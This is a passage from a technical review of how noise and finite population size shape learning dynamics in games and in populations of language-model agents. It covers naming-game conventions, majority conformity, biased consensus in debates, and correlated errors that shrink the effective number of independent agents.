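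Games like matching pennies have no equilibrium in pure strategies, so the noise persists. Pangallo and colleagues' example of a stable fixed point in such a game has strong memory loss, with λ = 0.2. Deviations from it shrink to less than 1 percent of their size in one cycle, compared with 40 percent in Galla's rock-paper-scissors. Successive moves in Pangallo and colleagues' simulation had no detectable correlation, whereas a weakly damped system would show a clear rhythm. When they chose settings that made the deterministic learners behave chaotically, the noisy learners did too.

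These results are compatible with Galla's. Noise produces strong cycles when players chase each other around a mixed equilibrium and forget slowly. It has little effect when they settle on pure strategies or forget quickly. Nobody has established how often real training runs meet the conditions for strong cycles.

### Noise that never fades

Noise has more drastic consequences if it persists even when every player has settled on one action. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) analysed follow-the-regularised-leader, a widely used family of algorithms. Each player adds up what every action would have earned and favours the action with the highest total, while a penalty term keeps the player from committing to it completely. With the most common penalty, this is Galla's rule without memory loss. The researchers added continual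 random shocks to the payoffs.

In any game, at any noise level, every player provably comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy within a finite time, and does so again and again. Consider a player with two equally good actions. Let z be the difference between their total scores, so that the player chooses the first with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Independent shocks of strength σ to each score make z a random walk with nothing to pull it back. The player chooses one action with 99 percent probability when z reaches 4.6 in either direction, which takes an average time of about 10.6/σ² from z = 0, or 1,060 time units for σ = 0.1. As z wanders further, the player spends a growing share of its time close to one action or the other.

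The argument depends on perfect memory. If the player forgets at a rate of 0.1 per time unit, z typically stays within 0.32 of zero, and the probability stays between roughly 42 and 58 percent. The player would still come close to a pure strategy eventually, but only after an exponentially long time.

The effect is clearest in games such as matching pennies, where deterministic learners cycle forever at a constant distance from the equilibrium. Noise makes the average distance, measured by a quantity similar to Claussen and Traulsen's H, grow without limit. The players leave any region away from the edges within a finite average time, but their average time to return is infinite. They do not settle on a pure strategy, because the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium.

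Strict Nash equilibria remain stable. Near such an equilibrium, the equilibrium action's lead in score grows in proportion to time, while the random part of the difference grows only slightly faster than the square root of time. A player who starts close enough is therefore very likely to stay close and converge to the equilibrium. Cauvin and colleagues proved that no other single state has this property, and that learning under such noise can converge only to a pure Nash equilibrium. In one of their example games, about half of all starting points lead deterministic learners to a mixed state, but none do when there is any noise.

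In matching pennies, noise overturns a prediction of neutral cycles rather than stability. Weaker noise takes longer to do this, with a time limit proportional to 1/σ². If the shocks came from sampling batches of moves, that limit would be proportional to batch size, much like the time Realpe-Gomez and colleagues measured at the neutral threshold.

But the theorems about pure strategies and cycles do not cover sampling noise, because they assume that the shocks have a minimum strength in every direction, whatever the players are doing. Galla's noise vanishes when the opponent always makes the same move. The shocks in Cauvin and colleagues' model also need not depend on the number of agents, and they may hit all players at once, so they resemble the weather in a plankton model more than random births and deaths.

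The effect of noise also depends on where it enters. In an older model that adds noise to imitation instead of to a learner's scores, strong enough noise makes every pure strategy in every game stable, even those that nobody has a reason to play.

Persistent noise does not always drive players to extremes. In an example from *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025), two players adjust unrestricted quantities instead of probabilities, and are steadily pulled towards the equilibrium. Noise of strength σ keeps them from settling exactly there, but their typical distance from it is only σ.

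### From two learners to many

Galla's cycles occur with two players, and a thousand learners would not necessarily cycle together. Suppose two groups of 1,000 learners play rock-paper-scissors against each other with Γ = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and batches of 10. If each learner observes its own random sample of moves, the sampling errors are independent and mostly cancel in the group average. These errors then make the share of a group playing rock vary by only about 0.2 percentage points, although each learner's own probability of playing rock still varies by several. If everyone in a group observes the same ten moves, they all make the same error, and the group average varies by 6.7 points, as a player's probability does in a single pair.

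*A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction in general terms, treating noise that is private to each agent separately from global noise. Private noise becomes deterministic in an infinite population, because the fraction of agents receiving each possible shock matches its probability.

Most mean-field models of learning describe the private case. In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020), an agent's reward depends only on its own action and the share of agents choosing each action. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) derives equations for many Q-learners on a network by replacing the action probabilities of an agent's neighbours with the population average. This leaves out correlations between neighbours,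 as well as fluctuations that depend on how many neighbours an agent has. The paper checks the equations against simulations of individual agents, since the approximation can fail on a finite network.

Most results on finite numbers of agents concern how wrong the mean-field solution is. According to the survey *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022), an agent that follows the mean-field solution in a game with N players can gain only a little by deviating, and this gain goes to zero as N grows. This result is about incentives and doesn't guarantee that learners will find the solution or stay near it.

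*Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) splits the gap between the path of N agents and the mean-field path into new noise at each step and bias carried over from earlier steps. If each step shrinks an existing gap to at most a fraction α of its size, the total error is at most 1/(1 − α) times the error from a single step, however long the process runs. This factor is 10 at α = 0.9 and 100 at α = 0.99. The condition rules out neutral and unstable fixed points, and the guarantee weakens as α approaches 1, just as quasi-cycles grow stronger when damping is weak.

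*Robust Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Finite-Population Games* (2025) notes that a finite population can reach the equilibrium exactly only if the equilibrium is one of its possible splits. For example, ten agents who must each choose one action cannot split into exact thirds. The paper also finds that when agents give too little weight to payoffs, random variation dominates and its variance grows as the population gets smaller.

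Adding agents can also change the deterministic equations. Bladon and Galla (2011), in *Learning to play public good games*, extended the batch model to several players who can contribute to a common pool, free ride or stay out. They found noise-driven cycles there too. But the amount of memory loss at which the deterministic fixed point becomes stable differed between groups of three, four and five, because each player's payoff depends on everyone else in the group. Varying the group size would therefore change both the game and the noise, whereas varying the batch size changes only the noise.

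### Batch noise in training a language model

The ratio of learning rate to batch size also determines the noise in neural network training. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses a language model that learns from its own answers to many problems, without outside correction. An update on one problem shifts the answers to others, so the problems influence one another much as agents do. Under some conditions, this coupling amplifies a small shared shift until the model's behaviour collapses.

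Each update uses a random batch of B problems, and the sampling error causes the initial shift. The effective size of this shift is proportional to √(η/B), where η is the learning rate. A batch 100 times as large therefore makes the initial shift ten times smaller. But the shift then grows exponentially, so the larger batch only delays the collapse by the time the shift takes to grow tenfold. If engineers also raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, as a common rule of thumb recommends, the initial shift stays the same.

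## What has been found in populations of language-model agents?

Researchers must measure how language models respond to one another before comparing a group of them with a mean-field equation, because the models don't follow a prewritten rule as the players in Galla's models do. Most experiments of this kind give agents an arbitrary choice, such as which of two words to use, so that no outside fact favours either answer.

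### The naming game

In the naming game, agents meet in pairs and try to use the same word for something, with no central authority choosing the word. Luc Steels proposed it in the 1990s as a model of how languages form, and researchers have since run it with people. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran it with language models. The populations settled on one word, and they could favour one word over another even when individual agents had no initial preference.

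In Flint and colleagues' version, each agent gains 100 points if the two agents' words match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its last five meetings and describes the goal as maximising its own points, without mentioning a larger group.

Flint and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven socially meaningful word pairs, such as "man" and "woman". Running thousands of agents with live model calls would cost too much, so most of the results come from simulations using the tables of word probabilities described earlier. The tables seem reliable. For Phi-4 with a memory of three meetings, they compared the table's probabilities for 64 memory states with 1,000 direct answers from the model for each state. The two differed at the 5 percent significance level in four states, and about three would do so by chance. Groups of live models also behaved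 much like the simulated groups in the three cases they checked.

In groups of 24, the winning word often did not reflect the agents' first choices. Interaction sometimes strengthened an existing preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference among neutral agents. When the choice was between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi-4 groups converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his", although individual agents of all four models started with nearly identical tendencies. This can happen because an agent that is neutral with an empty memory may still treat the two words differently after a failed match. That asymmetry is part of the model's response rule, so it appears in the mean-field equation and does not depend on chance.

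### Small groups can settle on either word

Chance affects how reliably a group's favoured word wins. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" were individually neutral, but groups of them favoured "African". It won 59.9 percent of runs with 3 agents (62.6 percent in the preprint), 72.0 percent with 10, 98.1 percent with 100 and 100 percent with 1,000.

Agreement on either word is stable in the mean-field equation for this pair, with largest eigenvalues of −0.62 for "White" and −0.92 for "African". A population with empty memories starts in the basin of attraction of "African", so the equation predicts that "African" always wins. In a small group, a few early coincidences can move the population into the basin of "White", and agents then converge on that word because they tend to follow what they remember. Noise therefore changes which stable state the group reaches, while both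 states remain stable.

A rough calculation accounts for the numbers. It assumes that the population starts a fixed distance from the boundary between the basins and that early fluctuations shrink as 1/√N. The chance of crossing the boundary is then the area in the tail of a bell curve, starting at a number of standard deviations proportional to √N. With the constant of proportionality set from the result for 10 agents, the calculation predicts that "White" should win about 37 percent of runs with 3 agents and 3.3 percent with 100, compared with 40 and 1.9 percent in the simulations. With 1,000 agents, it predicts about three wins in a billion runs.

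The length of the runs fits this explanation. Small groups agreed on one word or the other within a few rounds (a round is N meetings). In groups of intermediate size, some runs stayed mixed for much longer. The typical time to agreement grew only as the logarithm of N, much more slowly than if drift alone produced agreement.

Flint and colleagues define a critical size N_c above which every run that reaches agreement ends with the same word. N_c was 2 for Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White". The same pattern appeared when agents could also exchange short explanations of their choices, though the cost of those runs limited the group sizes the researchers could test.

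### Agreements that mean-field theory calls unstable

Both agreements are stable in 32 of the 44 combinations of four models and eleven pairs. These are all eleven combinations for GPT-4o, all eleven for Phi-4, eight for Qwen and two for Llama. When a small group settles on the less favoured word in one of these cases, the mean-field equation also allows that outcome.

The exceptions are ten combinations, eight with Llama and the rest with Qwen, in which agreement on one of the two words is unstable. If everyone uses that word and a few agents then remember the other one, the other word spreads. For Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay", agreement on "straight" is unstable (eigenvalue +0.26) and agreement on "gay" is stable (−0.06). Large groups accordingly converged on "gay", but groups of fewer than six agents settled more often on "straight", the word individual agents preferred.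 In 20 runs at each group size tested, live Llama agents gave results close to the simulations for this pair.

Llama's choice between "less" and "more" is an even clearer case, because agreement on either word is unstable. The mean-field equation predicts that both words stay in use. Large groups did fail to agree, but small groups always agreed. The result was similar for "old" and "young", where agreement on "young" is unstable and agreement on "old" is neutral to within rounding error.

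An unstable agreement can last in a small group because instability needs a disturbance to amplify. If the model almost never answers "more" once every agent remembers only "less", disturbances are very rare. The agreement is then in effect an absorbing state, even though a single dissenter could undo it. The plankton extinctions that Bonachela and colleagues simulated are similar, because a finite population ends in a state that it should leave according to the averaged equations.

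These cases contradict the mean-field prediction more directly than the GPT-4o results do, with two reservations. First, the simulations stop once at least 98 percent of the last 3N meetings have produced a match. With five agents, that means 15 matches in a row, or about six meetings per agent, which is barely enough to fill everyone's memory. The runs therefore show that small groups reach these agreements, but not how long they would keep them. Second, noise is not the only difference between very small groups and the mean-field equation. The equation assumes that partners' memories are independent, but two agents who only ever meet each other have mirror-image memories.

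### How sampled messages break a tie

Tanaka studied a simpler version of the game, with no points and no correct answer, in which only the listener learns from each message. Each agent holds a probability for every label. A message contains m labels drawn from the speaker's probabilities (this m is unrelated to the majority margin used elsewhere), and the listener moves each of its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that label's share of the message.

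Suppose there are K labels and every agent gives each of them a probability of 1/K. Each message pushes the population average in a random direction, and the pushes cancel over many runs. But their squares do not cancel. Let U be the sum of the squares of the average probabilities, which is 1/K at a perfect tie and 1 at full agreement. At a tie, each message raises U on average by

(α²/(mN²))·(1 − 1/K)

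Nothing brings U back down, so the population drifts towards agreement. Longer messages weaken this drift because they reveal more of what the speaker believes.

Now give one of two labels a small advantage. When a speaker's probability for the first label is p, let the odds of sending it be eʰ times p/(1 − p), which for small h raises the probability of sending it by about hp(1 − p). If all agents hold roughly the same p, the average change in one round and the variance of that change are

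drift = αh·p(1 − p)

variance = (α²/(mN))·p(1 − p)

Let π(p) be the probability that the first label eventually wins from p. On average, one more round cannot change that probability, so

αh·p(1 − p)·π′ + ½(α²/(mN))·p(1 − p)·π″ = 0

The factor p(1 − p) cancels, leaving π″ = −2Γπ′ with Γ = mNh/α. Since π(0) = 0 and π(1) = 1, the solution is

π(p) = (1 − e^(−2Γp))/(1 − e^(−2Γ))

and from an even start, p = ½, it becomes the logistic rule

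probability that the favoured label wins = 1/(1 + e^(−Γ))

Chance dominates when Γ is well below 1, and the bias dominates when it is well above 1. Tanaka's critical size is where the two are comparable:

N_c ≈ α/(m|h|)

With α = 0.5, m = 1 and h = 0.01, this comes to 50 agents. The favoured label wins 54 percent of the time in a group of 8 and 73 percent of the time in a group of 50. In a group of 800, it loses about one time in nine million.

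The assumption that agents hold the same belief is poor at α = 0.5, because each listener has just moved halfway towards a single label. When m = 1, allowing for the resulting spread in beliefs multiplies Γ by 1 − α. The favoured label then wins 52 percent of the time with 8 agents and 99.97 percent with 800, and the critical size doubles to 100. At α = 1 every agent soon becomes certain of one label, so a bias that affects only undecided speakers no longer matters.

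This rule doesn't describe Flint and colleagues' GPT-4o groups well. If we set Γ from their result for 10 agents, then with 100 agents the less favoured word should win about one run in 12,000, but it won about one in 50. The bell-curve estimate above came much closer. In Tanaka's model, the bias and chance both act until the end, whereas GPT-4o agents reinforce whichever word takes an early lead, so the bias has less time to correct chance swings towards the less favoured word.

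Tanaka also considers agents that exaggerate or understate their leanings by raising each probability to the power 1/T before choosing a label. Even without noise, small leads grow if T is below 1 and shrink if T is above 1, so the mean-field equation predicts a stable tie when T is above 1. Drift still outweighs the pull back to the tie in groups smaller than about α/(m|1/T − 1|), which is roughly 25 agents for T = 1.02, α = 0.5 and m = 1. This threshold is the closest counterpart in the language-model work to the ant colony's critical size, below which noise drives ants away from a stable even split. Tanaka examined the effect of T in simulations of the model but did not test this prediction with language models.

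### Tests on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5

Tanaka tested the drift predictions on groups of 2 to 32 agents running GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents chose among three meaningless five-letter labels and saw the last ten messages they had received. Each group played for 30 rounds, with five runs at each size.

Both models followed the predicted scaling. Early growth in agreement fell roughly as 1/N² per message, and the number of messages needed for agreement rose roughly as N². A single fitted value of α for each model described the growth of agreement at all group sizes. In a separate test with four GPT-4o agents, early drift fell roughly as 1/m as the number of labels per message, m, increased from one to four.

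The measurements are noisier than this agreement suggests. Tanaka estimated U from one sampled answer per agent, which exaggerates agreement in small groups. For example, two agents answering at random would score 0.67 on average instead of 0.33. The times to agreement also exclude runs in which the agents had not agreed by the end, which makes slow groups look faster than they are.

The logistic rule has had a weaker test. The GPT-4o groups that chose between "Dog" and "Cat" behaved as the rule predicts with both 8 and 800 agents, but without a separate measurement of h, we can't tell whether the change happens at the predicted size. Distinguishing a 54 percent chance of winning from a 50 percent chance would take about 600 runs.

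### Why some large groups fail to agree

In Flint's and Tanaka's experiments, larger groups become more predictable. De Marzo and colleagues reported in 2024 that groups of language models stop reaching agreement beyond a critical size. Agreement needs a majority force β above 1, so they defined the critical size as the number of agents N at which β falls to 1. In groups of 50, some models always reached full agreement and others never did. The critical size was about 50 for Llama 3 70B. For the most capable models, they could give only lower limits of around 1,000, which is larger than the groups in which humans typically coordinate.

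This threshold is the opposite of what we would expect from a finite-size effect, because fluctuations shrink in larger groups and so should disturb an agreement less. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that the threshold reflects how models read long lists. The majority states require β to exceed 1 whatever the value of N, so group size can remove them only by changing β, which measures how well an agent detects a slight majority among N listed opinions.

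Itkin measured β at different list lengths for six models. All six followed the majority at every length when three-quarters of the opinions were the same, but they differed when the majority was slight. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even slight majorities perfectly at every length, and DeepSeek's β stayed near 1.9, so none of these three had a critical size. For the other three models, β fell as the list got longer, giving a critical size of roughly 900 for GPT-4o and 1,600 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B.

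The best evidence that finite-number noise did not cause the critical size comes from changing the prompt. When Itkin told GPT-4o how many agents held each opinion, β stopped falling and the critical size disappeared. Adding these counts did not make the group larger, so it would not have removed a critical size caused by finite-number noise.

The tally doesn't show exactly what goes wrong. In another test, Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, and its accuracy did not fall with N. If it was reading the same lists, it could find the majority when asked but didn't do so when choosing its own opinion. "Perception limit" would then be a slightly misleading name. Under either explanation, the cause is a change in the response rule, not noise.

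The critical sizes are uncertain. Itkin's estimate for Llama 3.3 is about 30 times the earlier figure for Llama 3, and Itkin acknowledges that the method overestimates β in small groups. Newer measurements also suggest that β does not always decline as groups grow. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested three models on three pairs of opinions and found that β stayed steady or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents.

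### Majorities that oppose the agents' own bias

The same 2026 paper replaces meaningless letters with 100 pairs of mostly political and social opinions, on which models often have a leaning. Across nine models, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where m is again the majority margin and h is the model's bias. A majority against the bias is stable in the mean-field equation if β is above 1 and |h| is below

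√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh√(1 − 1/β)

At β = 1.5 this limit is 0.14, so a population can keep a majority for one opinion even if its agents would choose the other 60 percent of the time when opinion is evenly split. More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini.

Simulations with 50 live agents supported the theory. When Gemma agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards the first if they started evenly split. When 70 percent started with the second, some runs moved to the first and others stayed with the second. When 90 percent did, nearly all stayed with the second. The researchers then tested every model on 20 pairs of options, with ten runs per pair, starting each run with a large majority against the model's bias.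 The mean-field boundary separated the pairs for which the majority persisted from those for which it collapsed.

They also showed that adding agents that never change their opinion can reverse a group's majority. When 35 such agents joined 50 Gemma agents, the majority reversed and stayed reversed after they left. For a choice between renewable and non-renewable energy, where only one majority is stable, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. In some cases, adding less than 10 percent of the group's size was enough to reverse the majority.

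De Marzo and colleagues describe the misaligned majorities as able to persist indefinitely, but in a group of 50 this is true only well inside the boundary. At β = 1.5 and h = 0.1, which meet the condition, the escape calculation used earlier for the tanh rule predicts that a misaligned majority lasts only about 60 revisions per agent in a group of 50, compared with about 90,000 in a group of 500. In the smaller group, noise would therefore end a majority that is stable in mean-field theory soon enough to observe. Nobody has yet measured these escape times.

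The group also showed a memory effect. When the researchers gradually changed the number of stubborn agents and then reversed the change, the group switched at a different number on the way up than on the way down. Some of that lag may have arisen because the experiment allowed only 50 updates, or about one per agent, before each measurement. The reversal that lasted after the stubborn agents left is stronger evidence for two stable states.

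### Biased consensus in debates

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then answer again. Engineers use debates to improve accuracy, but they can also turn a slight shared bias into a unanimous one. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes the margin m after each round by

m(t + 1) = tanh[(λρN·m(t) + h)/T] + η(t)

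Here λ is how strongly an agent conforms, ρ the fraction of other agents whose answers it sees, h the bias, and T the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The last term, η, is noise of order 1/√(ρN) that arises because the number of agents is finite. Without noise or bias, a majority can sustain itself once λρN/T exceeds about 1. In a debate among a few agents, the noise should turn that sharp threshold into a gradual change.

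In this equation, a higher temperature makes each agent less predictable, but it also weakens the average pull towards the majority, even in an infinite population. So if a higher temperature prevents a biased consensus, that alone is not evidence that finite-number noise matters.

Okawa tested groups of models on choosing stocks and on judging which of two AI-written answers was better. At temperatures below about 0.5, a modest bias in the first round became a consensus within one or two more rounds, and the groups performed worse. For example, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents concentrated their portfolios in American stocks. Groups at higher temperatures resisted such biases better. In simpler tasks with no right answer, such as choosing between the letters O and I, agreement also declined gradually as temperature rose.

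Okawa interprets the gradual decline as a phase transition smoothed by the small size of the group. The experiments are consistent with this but do not isolate group size as the cause. A bias also smooths the transition in an infinite population, and at λ = 0 the equation gives tanh(h/T), which approaches unanimity at low temperatures without any social influence. This is relevant to the GPT models because Okawa's fits gave them negative values of λ. The growth of bias after the first round suggests interaction, but varying N at a fixed temperature and bias would better test whether small group size smooths the transition.

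The equation also assumes that ten agents with the same opinion exert ten times as much influence as one, which makes larger groups more conformist even without noise. In De Marzo and colleagues' measurements, however, agents' responses depended mainly on the share of the group holding an opinion and changed little between groups of 20 and 500. The number of agents holding an opinion could matter more in debates, which usually have three to ten participants.

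Mixing models reduced the bias. Groups of three identical agents running GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek ended with average margins between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the bias Okawa added, while margins in mixed groups stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. The equation closely predicted the mixed results, although Okawa had fitted it only to identical groups. Averaging different response curves produces a less steep curve, so mixing also reduces the bias in an infinite population.

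### What "critical size" means in each study

These studies use similar language for thresholds with different causes. Okawa does not name a critical size, but the debate equation implies one.

| Study | What happens at the threshold | What larger groups do | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint and colleagues | One word begins to win every run that reaches agreement | Agree on a predictable word | Fluctuations become too small to change the winner |
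| Tanaka | Bias and drift become comparable, at N ≈ α/(m\|h\|) | Amplify the bias | Drift weakens as N grows |
| De Marzo and colleagues (2024) | The majority force β falls to 1 | Fail to agree | Agents respond less to slight majorities in long lists |
| Okawa | Conformity overcomes randomness, at N ≈ T/(λρ) | Agree, often on a bias | The equation adds up the influence of every voice |

Random fluctuations from finite population size set only Flint's and Tanaka's thresholds. The other two thresholds would remain without these fluctuations, because the population size N changes the averaged equation itself.

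### A single choice or repeated switching?

None of these experiments shows a group repeatedly switching between agreements by chance. Flint and colleagues end each run at agreement, and Tanaka's runs last 30 rounds, mainly to measure how quickly groups first agree. Okawa's debates on stocks and on judging answers last seven rounds. In De Marzo and colleagues' 2026 experiments, some groups that start near the boundary between basins change sides and then settle. Groups in those experiments switch back and forth only when the researchers add stubborn agents. Flint and colleagues' large Llama groups that never agree on "less" or "more" keep using both words rather than alternating between two agreements.

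The evidence therefore concerns populations that choose a side once, usually early. Testing for repeated switching would not require a large population. A group of 50 unbiased agents with β = 1.2 should switch sides about once every 100 revisions per agent, or roughly every 5,000 model calls. If the model follows majorities much more closely, the test would need a smaller group or a far longer run.

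## How many independent agents does a population of AI systems contain?

The escape times and critical sizes given so far for language-model agents assume that agents influence one another but otherwise make their random choices independently. If the same headline or software update sways many agents at once, their deviations no longer cancel, and a large population can fluctuate as much as a small one.

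### Correlation and the effective number

Suppose each of N agents chooses A with probability p. Counting A as 1 and B as 0, a single choice has a variance of p(1 − p). If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, each pair has a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The variance of the share choosing A is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

Var(share) = [p(1 − p)/N]·[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

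Independent agents would give p(1 − p)/N, so the population fluctuates as much as

N_eff = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent agents. The statistician Leslie Kish used the same correction for surveys that sample people in clusters.

With ρ = 0.01, 1,000 agents fluctuate as much as about 91 independent ones. At an even split, this raises the standard deviation of the share choosing A from 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. A million agents fluctuate like about 100, which is the limit for any population at this correlation because N_eff never exceeds 1/ρ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that the variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ instead of zero as the population grows. A correlation too small to notice in a pair of agents can therefore cause most of the fluctuation in a large population. Among 10,000 agents, ρ = 0.0001 is enough to double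 the variance.

Imitation also correlates agents' opinions, but N_eff still grows with N. When majority-following agents have β = 0.9, the variance of their average opinion is ten times that of coin tossers at every population size. The correlation ρ between two agents' opinions is therefore about 9/N, and N_eff is about N/10. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) prove in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that N_eff can grow in proportion to N only if ρ falls at least as fast as 1/N. The theory of demographic noise already accounts for imitation, but not for any correlation between agents' random choices that remains once the population's current state is known. From here on, ρ refers only to this remaining correlation.

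The effective number gives the size of typical fluctuations but not the chance of very large ones. In the model of *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), all agents share one outcome with probability ρ and otherwise act independently. With ρ = 0.01, 1,000 agents tossing coins would, on average, toss independently in 99 rounds out of 100 and all get the same result in the other. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) instead adds a shared disturbance at every step, which for the same ρ would move the share of heads by about 5 percentage points in a typical round.

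This difference affects escape times. Suppose agents with β = 1.2 all revise at once, and 83 percent of them hold the majority opinion. If they all adopt the same opinion in 1 percent of rounds, and that opinion is the minority one 17 percent of the time, the majority flips about once every 600 rounds, regardless of population size. It is therefore unsafe to replace N with N_eff in the escape formula.

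### Shared bias and shared randomness

Copies of one model can have independent noise. The model's weights turn a prompt into a probability for each possible answer, and a random draw then picks one. Two copies with the same prompt have the same probabilities, but if each makes its own draw, their answers are independent, like flips of two coins with the same bias. If each copy chooses A with probability 0.6, then p = 0.6 in the mean-field equation, and the gap between 60 percent and the share of copies that choose A still typically shrinks as 1/√N.

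Shared randomness arises when p itself changes unpredictably for everyone at once. If p varies from round to round around an average p̄, the correlation is

ρ = Var(p)/[p̄(1 − p̄)]

If a headline randomly shifts every agent's probability of choosing A to the same value, either 45 or 55 percent, then ρ = 0.01. Even this small shift limits a population of any size to the equivalent of at most 100 independent agents.

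An input shared by all the agents creates a bias if it stays constant, as with a fixed prompt or a search tool that always favours one source. It creates shared randomness if it varies, as when an operator rewrites the prompt every morning or the search tool occasionally returns the same wrong page to everybody. An update to the weights also changes every copy's response rule on the same day. These shared inputs are likely to matter more as agents take on more tasks in shared codebases and markets, a trend reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

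Using several models can help if their shocks are separate. For groups of n agents each, with correlation ρ_W within a group and ρ_B between groups, Bertalanič and Fortuna's formula becomes

N_eff = N/[1 + (n − 1)ρ_W + (N − n)ρ_B]

If updates within each model have correlation ρ_W = 0.01 and updates in different models are uncorrelated, dividing the population equally among three models raises the ceiling on the effective number of independent agents from 100 to 300. A headline shown to all three models would correlate their updates and lower the ceiling again.

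### Common noise in mean-field games

Mathematicians call shared randomness common noise. Carmona, Delarue and Lacker (2014), in *Mean field games with common noise*, study games in which each player has a private source of noise and one further source affects them all. In a simple version, player i's position changes by

dXᵢ = (drift)·dt + σ·dWᵢ + σ₀·dB

where Wᵢ is the private noise and B the common noise. Averaged over N players, the noise has a variance of σ²/N + σ₀² per unit of time. Only the first term depends on the number of players. If σ₀ is a tenth of σ, common noise is the larger of the two in any population of more than 100.

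Mean-field theory can include common noise, but its equation then becomes random. *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games* (2015) explains that common noise makes the path of the whole population depend on which shocks occur, however many players there are, whereas equilibria without it are deterministic. According to *Forward-backward stochastic differential equations with monotone functionals and mean field games* (2016), many of the usual techniques for solving the population's equations no longer apply with common noise.

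### Many agents, one learner

Training can correlate agents completely. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning often use parameter sharing, in which one neural network controls all the agents. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), all the agents store their experiences in one memory, and each update uses a random batch from it. A sampling error in that batch changes every agent's behaviour at once. The agents may still explore independently, so a population of N agents can have N sources of noise in its actions while containing only one learner.

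Agents can share a network and a memory even when researchers call their learning independent, as in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). There, an identity label in each agent's input lets the agents take different roles. Each update uses a batch of 64 experiences, however many agents there are.

In other set-ups, the batch grows with the population. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) notes that sharing weights in effect multiplies the batch size by the number of matching agents. Each update is then less noisy, but all the agents still share the remaining error. A thousand agents trained this way resemble one learner with a very large batch. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation* also describes a version with a separate network for each group of agents. That version has at most as many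 independent learners as groups.

Language-model agents can share weights too. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a single model to rewrite queries, select documents and write answers, with only the prompt determining its role. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) compared sharing trainable weights across roles with giving each role its own. The shared weights learned from every role's output and, in all but one comparison, moved farther from their starting point than the separate weights did. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will increasingly train agents as a team instead of relying on prompts. If that happens, the number of separately trained networks may become more informative than the number of agents.

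### What correlated errors reveal about ρ

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

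Other researchers have used such correlations to estimate how many independent models a group is equivalent to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models classifying software packages were equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, so by the same formula the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

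These studies measure correlation across questions, so they don't show that a large population of language models fluctuates like two agents. Suppose a model always answers half the questions correctly and always gets the other half wrong. Its copies' errors have a correlation of 1 across questions, yet there is no randomness on any given question. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) show in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* that, for independent samples from one model, the correlation measures how much questions differ in difficulty. They use the formula for ρ above, with questions in place of rounds.

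Kohli tried to control for question difficulty by shuffling each model's errors among questions on which human annotators disagreed to a similar degree. After shuffling, the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for humans explains little of it. But a question that is easy for people can still mislead models. Kohli also ran the judges at temperature zero, which largely removes random sampling. Most of the correlation must therefore come from fixed biases that the models share, and these belong in the mean-field equation.

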